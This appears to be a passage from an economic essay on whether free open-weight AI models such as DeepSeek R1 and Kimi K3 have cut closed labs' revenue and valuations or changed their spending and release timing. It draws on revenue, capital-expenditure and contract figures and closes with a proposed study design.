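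Cheap closed models like this one could be a response to open models, to other closed labs or to both. GPT-5-Nano costs about a sixth of the gateway's average price and DeepSeek's V4 Flash about a sixteenth, so OpenAI's model costs less than three times as much as DeepSeek's. Among models with equal benchmark scores in 2025, closed models cost more than seven times as much as open ones. GPT-5-Nano and V4 Flash may not be equally good, but the smaller price gap suggests that open models put the most pressure on the cheapest closed ones. Anthropic's least expensive model, Haiku 4.5, costs about two-thirds of the average, so customers who want to pay much less have to switch to another company.

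The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control* reports that speakers at the publication's conference credited both open models and cheaper releases from Anthropic and OpenAI with helping businesses limit their costs. Labs may also give large customers private discounts, which Vercel's figures would exclude because they value every request at the list price. The labs may therefore have earned less than the figures imply.

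Discounts matter because customers can use a free model to bargain for a lower price without switching to it. Patience (2026), in *Edition 15*, argues that open-weight models "don't need to win market share to set the price". If so, market shares understate the pressure free models put on prices. But customers could also bargain using a closed rival such as Gemini, so even a record of every discount wouldn't be enough to tell which competitor caused each one.

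The strongest developers face plenty of competition from one another. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) finds that the number of developers offering the best performance available at some price rose from two to eight in three years, and that a developer usually stays in this group for only a few months. The eight include both American and Chinese companies, so closed labs would face strong competitors even if every open-weight developer stopped releasing models.

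### How revenue can grow while prices fall

Anthropic's revenue has grown too fast for free models to have done obvious damage. Its revenue was nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, when it made an operating loss of more than $8 billion, according to the reports that Peterson cites. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, its revenue was $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%, which implies a profit of about $1.8 billion before the costs that the adjustment leaves out. OpenAI reported revenue of about $2 billion a month in March, and Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year in May, for a combined rate of at least $71 billion a year.

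The labs don't keep all of this money. The cloud marketplaces that handle nearly half of Anthropic's revenue took about 16% of those sales in fees in 2025. Some labs may count such sales before fees and others after, so the sum of their revenues is only a rough total.

Lower prices alone can't explain the growth. Demirer and colleagues found that when a company hosting a model cut its price by 10%, its customers' token use rose by slightly more than 10%. Some of that increase would have come from customers switching from other hosts of the same model, so a market-wide price cut should raise usage by less. If customers had kept using AI for the same things, falling prices would probably have reduced total spending. Instead, Menlo Ventures (2026), an investor in Anthropic, estimates in *The State of Enterprise AI* that businesses' spending on AI more than quadrupled in a year, to $177 billion.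 Much of that money must have paid for new uses.

Suppose a lab charges $10 per job for 100 million routine jobs a year, so it earns $1 billion. A year later, a free model can do those jobs just as well and costs $1 per job to run, so the lab can charge no more than $1 and earns $100 million from them. But the lab has also released a new model that can do 50 million harder jobs, which no free model can do, and it charges $40 for each. Its total revenue has risen to $2.1 billion, even though the free model has cut its revenue from routine jobs by 90%.

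A lab's revenue could more than double and still fall short of the $3 billion it would have earned if a free model hadn't existed. Its accounts would show only the growth. Growth like Anthropic's is therefore good evidence that free models haven't stopped the labs from making money, but it can't rule out that the labs would have earned more without them.

The example assumes the lab can charge different prices for routine and hard jobs, for instance by selling a small model alongside its best one. A lab that sold only the expensive model would lose all the routine jobs and earn $2 billion.

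How much a lab loses also depends on how long free models take to catch up. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models*, reports from Vercel's data that AI models have a half-life of six weeks. If that means a model's use halves every six weeks after its release, 95% of its lifetime use comes in the first six months. A free model that took six months to match it could compete on equal terms for only the remaining 5%. One that took three months could compete for 22%. But older free models limit the new model's price from the first day.

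This makes the labs' income depend on a steady supply of better models. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that using AI to improve AI is the core of its business plan, and that the company will lose to its rivals if it can't do this. Free models make a lab's revenue fall sooner if it stops improving, but they don't necessarily increase what it gains from its next upgrade.

Lambert, who writes the blog Interconnects, expects the split to last, with a few closed labs dominating the frontier much as a few companies dominate cloud computing. Lambert also expects open models to create more value overall, but spread across many companies.

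### What investors expect

The theory of defensive publication is about what a leader expects to earn, which current revenue only partly shows. The prices investors pay for shares in the labs are more direct evidence. Peterson lists the valuations the companies announced when they raised money. OpenAI's rose from $300 billion in March 2025 to $852 billion a year later, and Anthropic's rose from $183 billion in September 2025 to $965 billion in May 2026. Both kept rising after K3. By early October, OpenAI was reportedly seeking to raise money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and investors expected Anthropic to be worth $2 trillion or more when it listed its shares.

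Investors evidently didn't think free models had ruined the labs' prospects. But these valuations make sense only if investors are wrong about very little. Peterson calculates how much revenue each company would need in ten years to justify its price in the spring of 2026. Anthropic would need $386 billion a year if investors want a 10% annual return and the company eventually keeps 40% of its revenue as cash. If competition held that margin to 25%, it would need $638 billion.

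In Peterson's main calculation, about three-quarters of each company's value comes from cash it would earn after the tenth year. A free model that lowers prices for a few months should therefore matter much less to investors than the prospect of free models staying close to the frontier for decades. Peterson notes that the releases aren't guaranteed to continue.

These valuations are imperfect evidence too. Investors in a funding round often get protections that other shareholders lack, so the valuation can exaggerate what the whole company is worth. Some investors also sell computing power to the labs, and may accept a high share price to win the labs' business. As with revenue, the labs might have been worth even more without free models.

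The best-known market reaction to an open-weight release was a fall in the share price of Nvidia, a chipmaker. DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025. A week later, Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day, which wiped almost $600 billion off its market value. DeepSeek had reported training its models with relatively little computing power, and investors worried that AI developers would need fewer of Nvidia's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares, so there was no similar measure of how investors expected R1 to affect their profits. A closed model that was equally good and equally cheap to train might have caused a similar fall in Nvidia's shares.

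Björkegren compared how markets moved around 47 model releases, 23 open and 24 closed, between late 2022 and 2025. The study measures changes from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after. The yield on long-term US government bonds fell by about 10 basis points, or a tenth of a percentage point, around the typical closed release and rose by about the same amount around the typical open one.

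The difference between open and closed releases held up better in further tests than the rise around open releases did. The difference didn't seem to depend on how good the model was or, among open releases, on whether a Chinese company had made it. That suggests investors cared about openness itself, if they were reacting to the models at all. But the release windows add up to more than 1,400 trading days in a period of about 700, so the average day falls in about two of them. Björkegren uses a regression to separate the overlapping effects. This works only if the effects add together and if other economic news didn't tend to coincide with one kind of release.

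Even if the effect is real, bond yields are weak evidence about the labs' profits. Yields can rise because investors expect faster growth, higher inflation or more borrowing. Björkegren suggests, for example, that open models may lead companies to borrow to invest in AI of their own. Companies could do that whether the leading labs were earning more or less.

Share prices would be more informative. Björkegren found some signs that American technology companies closely tied to AI did worse around open releases than around closed ones, especially in 2023 and 2024, but the results were too noisy to rely on. A more recent working paper, *AI Premium*, finds unusually high returns for companies whose shares tend to rise when the use of closed models grows, but no such premium for open-weight use. This suggests investors treat the growth of closed models as the more important economic news. But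 the pattern extends well beyond technology companies, and high returns may be a reward for risk, so the finding doesn't show what investors expect OpenAI or Anthropic to earn.

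## Have open releases slowed or sped up spending at the frontier?

Spending on AI rose sharply after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and it was still rising after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. If either release discouraged the leaders from spending, the effect was too small to see in the totals. But spending was already growing before K3, so the increase doesn't show that open releases sped up the race.

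### The largest technology companies

According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on data centers, chips and other capital equipment in the third quarter of 2026. That was 84% more than a year earlier and also 84% of their spending in all of 2024, which implies about $114 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and an average of about $62 billion a quarter in 2024. Some investors sold Nvidia's shares after R1 because they thought developers would need fewer chips, and they were wrong about at least the next year and a half.

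The table shows how much each company said it would spend in 2026, in billions of dollars.

| | Plan in January | Plan in July | Plan in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | Over 140 (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | Over 640 | 720–745 | 720–740 |

K3 can't have caused the rise between January and July, because it came out only in mid-July. *Kimi K3 drops*, an email newsletter issue, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, attributed the company's $20 billion increase to more expensive memory chips, not a bigger building program. Amazon was therefore planning to pay more for much the same equipment, which wouldn't speed up anyone's research.

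The total barely moved between July and October. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering computing capacity. The companies had already spent most of the year's money by then, though, so a response to K3 would be more likely to appear in their plans for 2027. Google has told investors to expect a significant increase that year, and Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more". Fitzgerald thinks the four companies' total could reach $1 trillion.

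Even a clear change in these plans would be an imperfect sign of racing. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computers to other companies, which can run free or closed models on them. If K3 persuaded more businesses to use AI, Amazon might build more data centers even as every closed lab cut its spending.

The companies may become more sensitive to free models because they are running out of their own cash. Fitzgerald calculates that the four had $62 billion left after capital spending over the past 12 months, down 70% from a year earlier. Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more than their operations brought in during the third quarter. At the start of June, six weeks before K3, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported that Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out.

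Oracle, which builds data centers for OpenAI and Meta, already relies heavily on debt. Its capital spending rose from $21.2 billion to $55.7 billion in its 2026 fiscal year, and it plans to spend $90–95 billion in the next one, according to the business site VKTR. S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to the lowest investment grade on July 16, the day Moonshot launched K3. The timing looks like a coincidence, since Oracle's borrowing was enough to explain the downgrade. But the downgrade shows how lenders could slow data center construction if they came to doubt the labs' profits.

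### Anthropic and OpenAI

Contracts for computing power are a more direct measure of what the leading labs intend to do. Before K3, Anthropic's disclosed contracts came to about $145 billion, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*. Anthropic's October prospectus revealed a much larger total, which reporters calculated differently. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counts at least $475 billion in cloud computing, or up to $750 billion with leased chips. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gives a range starting at $542 billion. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts the total at about $800 billion.

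These figures don't show that commitments grew fivefold in response to K3. The earlier figure covers only contracts that had become public, and Forlini dates $417 billion of the commitments to the end of 2025. InterCapital dates Anthropic's largest deal with Amazon to April 2026, which is also before K3.

Anthropic kept signing contracts after K3's release. Around September 30, it began leasing equipment for its own data centers, with rent of $125.2 billion over five years. Its agreements with SpaceX grew from a maximum of $45 billion in May to $120.5 billion by October, though some of that increase may have come before K3. Anthropic probably would not have taken on these obligations if it expected free models to ruin its business.

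The prospectus also reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models in the first half of 2026, four times the $2.4 billion it spent on running models for customers. The $9.7 billion is a rough measure of the company's spending on the race. The figures stop in June, so they can't show whether research spending changed after K3.

Long contracts may delay a free model's effect on a lab's spending. Kahn reports that Anthropic owes much of the money even if customers barely use its models, while many of those customers can leave with little or no notice. Suppose a lab would gain $4 billion by upgrading to a model that costs $3 billion to train, and a free model then cuts the gain to $2 billion. The lab should cancel the training run. But if it has already promised $2.5 billion of the cost to a cloud company and has no other use for the computers, canceling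 would save only $500 million, so it should go ahead. A free model might therefore affect the contracts a lab signs for later years before it affects any training run.

Investors have also kept providing money. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. Nvidia and Amazon, which sell computing to AI developers, provided $80 billion of it. In November, OpenAI raised another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026).

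*OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had wanted a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Expectations for Anthropic also slipped, and by late October some investors were discussing $1.5–1.7 trillion instead of $2 trillion, Parekh writes. Free models may have contributed, but Anthropic had just reported slower growth, and both companies were still worth far more than in the spring.

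Anthropic could keep spending for a long time even if investors became cautious. It raised $110.8 billion in the first half of the year and had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. At the rate it was spending on research computing, that money would last almost seven years, though the rate is likely to rise.

### Have labs brought releases forward?

A lab can also race by releasing a model sooner. On January 27, 2025, after R1 came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released o3-mini four days later, but Altman had said on January 17, before R1's release, that it was about two weeks away. The post is good evidence that OpenAI wanted to be seen responding to R1, but weaker evidence that R1 changed its schedule.

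*Moonshot's Red Queen*, an essay about K3, argues that free models will affect release dates more than spending. Anthropic finished the main stage of training its Mythos model in February 2026. It judged the model too good at finding and exploiting security flaws for general release, so in April it gave access only to a small group of software providers to help them fix their systems. It released Fable 5 more widely in June. K3 appeared in July, about five months after Mythos finished its main stage of training.

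Holding a model back for two months makes sense if open-weight models are at least six months behind, because defenders get time to prepare. If an open-weight model will match it within two months, the delay mostly keeps the closed model from people who would use it for defense. A lab that reasons this way would release sooner because of what its rivals may do, which counts as racing even if the lab spends no more money.

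This is a prediction about what labs will do, and K3 was only a partial test of it. The essay describes K3 as slow and weaker than the best closed models at logical reasoning. It also calls it doubtful that K3 could approach the score that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had just set on a cybersecurity test from AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute. Other pressures can work in the opposite direction. Testers had GPT-5.6 for two months before its June release, which OpenAI limited because the US government asked it to.

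Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company would slow frontier model development only as part of an industry-wide effort, which is one reason to expect that labs won't slow down alone. Each capable open-weight developer adds another company that would have to agree to a slowdown.

### Has catching up become cheaper?

The best-known evidence that trailing companies can catch up cheaply is DeepSeek's work. 心怡 (2026), in *资本开支越大，领先窗口越短*, reports that R1 matched OpenAI's o1 four months after o1's release. DeepSeek built R1 on its V3 model, which cost about $5.57 million to train, less than a tenth of what outsiders think GPT-4 cost. That figure covers only the final training run, not earlier experiments. DeepSeek also trained V3 itself instead of starting from another company's weights, so the low cost reflects its engineering more than any help from open releases.

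Published methods may have helped other developers. Moonshot's Attention Residuals technique, for example, lets each layer of a model draw selectively on the results of earlier layers. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that a model using the technique needed 20% less computing to perform as well as one with a standard design. But leading developers can use it too. If nobody already had an equivalent technique, it would save $20 million on a laggard's $100 million training run and $200 million on a leader's $1 billion run. Both could then train larger models for the same money, so the gap between them might not shrink.

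Released weights give more help to companies well behind the frontier. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* notes that Composer 2, the coding model Cursor built on Kimi K2.5, came out in March 2026. Composer 2 made Cursor a stronger competitor in coding, but Cursor still depended on Moonshot for the base model. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which are closer to the frontier, train their own large models from scratch.

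Those companies may have learned more from closed models than from open ones. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of training K3 on Claude's answers. Moonshot denies it and credits its own architecture, which it described in a technical report. If Anthropic is right, K3 is evidence that selling access to a leading model speeds up the seller's competitors, whether or not anyone releases weights.

Cheap models can also push out companies that are behind, as the theory predicts for a company that has to build its own model from scratch. In May 2024, DeepSeek cut its prices to about a hundredth of what OpenAI charged for GPT-4 Turbo. Alibaba responded with cuts of up to 97%, and Baidu made its main models free to use. The start-up 01.AI stopped training very large models in January 2025, and its team joined Alibaba's cloud business. However, closed models were also part of this price war, and large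 cloud companies could afford losses that a start-up couldn't. The survivors later raised their prices, which is easier with fewer competitors.

### The gap between open and closed models

At the end of July 2026, 心怡 wrote that the research group Epoch AI estimates open-weight models are about four months behind closed ones on average. According to Liu (2026), in *Another ‘DeepSeek moment’?*, Astral Codex Ten estimated six months, while some people in Silicon Valley feared that K3 had reduced the gap to weeks.

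How far open models trail closed ones depends partly on the task. Moonshot's K3 ranked first on a leaderboard for web page design, where the company's previous best was 18th, but it trailed the best closed models on harder reasoning. The gap also depends on whether it is measured from the closed model's release or from the end of its training. A lab may finish training a model months before releasing it, so an open model that arrives two months after the release could be five or six months behind what the lab has internally.

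The gap between open and closed models narrowed, then widened again. The investor Tunguz tracks scores on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. Closed models were far ahead in 2023. Open models stayed almost level for nearly a year after R1, then fell behind again when OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-5.2 and Fable 5. Chatbot Arena measures which answers people prefer in conversation, so it may miss differences that matter to a business.

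The lag in months between open and closed models can shrink even when open models get no closer in ability. Suppose the best closed model is 12 points ahead of the best open one on some test, and the frontier advances by two points a month. Open models are then six months behind. If the frontier speeds up to three points a month and open models keep pace, they are still 12 points behind but now only four months. The lag would also fall to four months if the frontier kept its original pace and open models caught up by four points. The lag alone therefore can't show whether open releases slowed the leaders.

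### How governments responded

People quickly began using Kimi K3 to argue about how to win the AI race. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows*, reports that David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, said the model showed "how you lose the AI race" and warned against regulation. The investor Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy. The psychologist Gary Marcus asked why American companies were spending $1 trillion when Chinese ones had spent so much less. They seem to have interpreted K3 to fit views they already held, so their statements are weak evidence that it changed anyone's mind.

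According to 心怡, OpenAI and Anthropic warned officials in Washington about the risks of Chinese open-weight models, while nearly 200 start-ups asked Trump not to block them. A ban on using the models would protect the closed labs' revenue, but it would affect spending at the frontier only if free models had been reducing that spending.

Export controls are probably more a cause of the open releases than a response to them. The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in 2022, more than two years before R1. Kyle Chan told Scientific American that the resulting shortage of computing power makes open weights more attractive to Chinese labs, though it isn't their only reason for releasing them. The US government also imposed its temporary export restrictions on Fable 5 before K3's release, citing concern that people could too easily get around the safeguards on the model's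 cybersecurity skills.

Free models weaken the case for restricting access to closed ones. *Moonshot's Red Queen* points out that keeping a closed model from a rival country works only if the rival has no alternative. For biological threats, it suggests that governments may have to control materials and equipment instead.

None of these responses shows that R1 or K3 caused a government to spend more.

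### Why rising spending doesn't settle the question

Demand is the most obvious of several other forces that have been pushing spending up. Miller (2026), in *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*, links Alphabet's and Microsoft's strong cloud growth in October to customers' demand for AI, and Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, describes Amazon's results similarly. Amazon's cloud revenue had already grown 36.7% over the year to the second quarter, and the company expected to be short of AI capacity through 2027. Amazon would have had good reason to build more capacity even if every AI model were closed.

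Each dollar spent on computing also brings in more revenue than it used to, which gives labs a reason to buy more. Parekh calculates that Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue at the start of 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. Free models might have reduced the return on computing somewhat, but the overall improvement was large enough to hide the effect.

Labs now expect computing power to speed up research as well as to run finished products. A lab that plans to use AI to build better AI, as Anthropic does, would want more of it even if prices for its current models were falling.

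Finally, the closed labs compete with one another. 心怡 reports that first place on Chatbot Arena, since renamed LMArena, changed hands 21 times in 39 months. In June 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to matching OpenAI's o3 at a quarter of the price, and OpenAI cut o3's price by 80%. Google's model was closed, though people tend to credit this kind of pressure to open releases.

Tunguz argues that open models speed up the race because competition encourages innovation. Tunguz's evidence is that OpenAI halved the cost of running its models, Moonshot developed a new architecture, and the whole industry is trying to catch up with Fable 5. But Fable 5 is a closed model, and OpenAI would want lower running costs whoever its competitors were. The examples show that the industry is competitive, but not that open weights in particular have sped it up.

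It is also possible that free models have slowed spending while other forces raised it. Nobody can observe what the four technology companies would have planned to spend in 2026 without free models. If the figure were $800 billion, free models would have cut it by almost 9%, to the actual plan of about $730 billion, which is still far more than the companies spent in 2025. If it were $650 billion, free models would have raised it by 12%.

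### What one release changes

Even if free models in general have a large effect, a single release may not, because it matters only until someone else would have released an equally good free model.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, makes this point about security. Keeping a dangerous model closed delays only the people who can't get a similar one in another way. In the model, people find a substitute at a constant average rate, so the chance that they still lack one after *t* months is

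*e*^(−*t*/*m*),

where *m* is the average number of months it takes.

The same formula applies to prices. Suppose that without K3, an equally good free model would have taken four months to appear on average. The chance that K3 is still making a difference is then 78% after one month, 37% after four months and 5% after a year. If a free model of that quality costs a closed lab $1 billion a month in revenue, K3 costs it $4 billion in total on average. Blaming K3 for every month of lower revenue would put the loss at $12 billion after a year, and the total would keep growing.

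K3 had plenty of potential substitutes. Tunguz notes that Thinking Machines Lab released its Inkling model the day before K3 appeared, and that Alibaba previewed Qwen 3.8 three days after. These models may not have been as good, but they suggest that a similar model would have arrived soon without K3. A few months' difference would matter little to a company deciding whether to lease data centers for five years.

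Commey's model assumes that substitutes arrive independently, which may not be true of open-weight models. Alibaba might release a model sooner to match K3, or it might hold back because K3 has already attracted the users Alibaba wanted. The calculation also doesn't apply to a decision that affects many developers at once. If China's government stopped all Chinese companies from releasing weights, the next equally good free model could take much longer to arrive.

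### How a study could separate the effects

A better test would begin with releases that were stronger than people expected. A lab that expected a free model would have changed its plans already, so comparing its spending just before and after the release would miss the response. Researchers could measure the surprise by comparing each model's benchmark scores with forecasts made a month or two earlier. They could then compare open releases with equally surprising closed ones to separate the effect of free weights from the effect of a strong new competitor.

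Next, they would need products that free models threaten to different degrees. A cheap model for routine customer service is more exposed than one that does difficult security research. Growing demand for AI should raise planned spending on both. If the lab's planned spending on the more exposed product grew less after a surprise, that would suggest the free model had discouraged investment in it.

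This comparison could still be misleading about the race as a whole. Suppose a lab plans to spend $10 billion on each of two products, and after a surprise release it plans $12 billion for the exposed product and $13 billion for the other. If spending on each would otherwise have grown to $13 billion, the release reduced the total by $1 billion. But if each would have grown to $12.5 billion, the lab moved $500 million from one product to the other and the total is unchanged. In that case the free model may have sped up progress at the frontier, because the money went to the harder work.

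Comparing whole companies would avoid this problem. A surprise release should affect total planned spending more at OpenAI and Anthropic, which depend on selling access to their models, than at Google. But there are few such companies, and they differ in many ways. They also publish little about their training budgets, and one training run can serve several products. Researchers would probably need access to internal spending plans from before and after each release.

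Björkegren's comparison of open and closed releases used part of this design, but it measured bond yields and share prices, not what labs planned to spend. Investors react within days, whereas a lab may take a year or more to change its budget, and by then several more free models will have come out.
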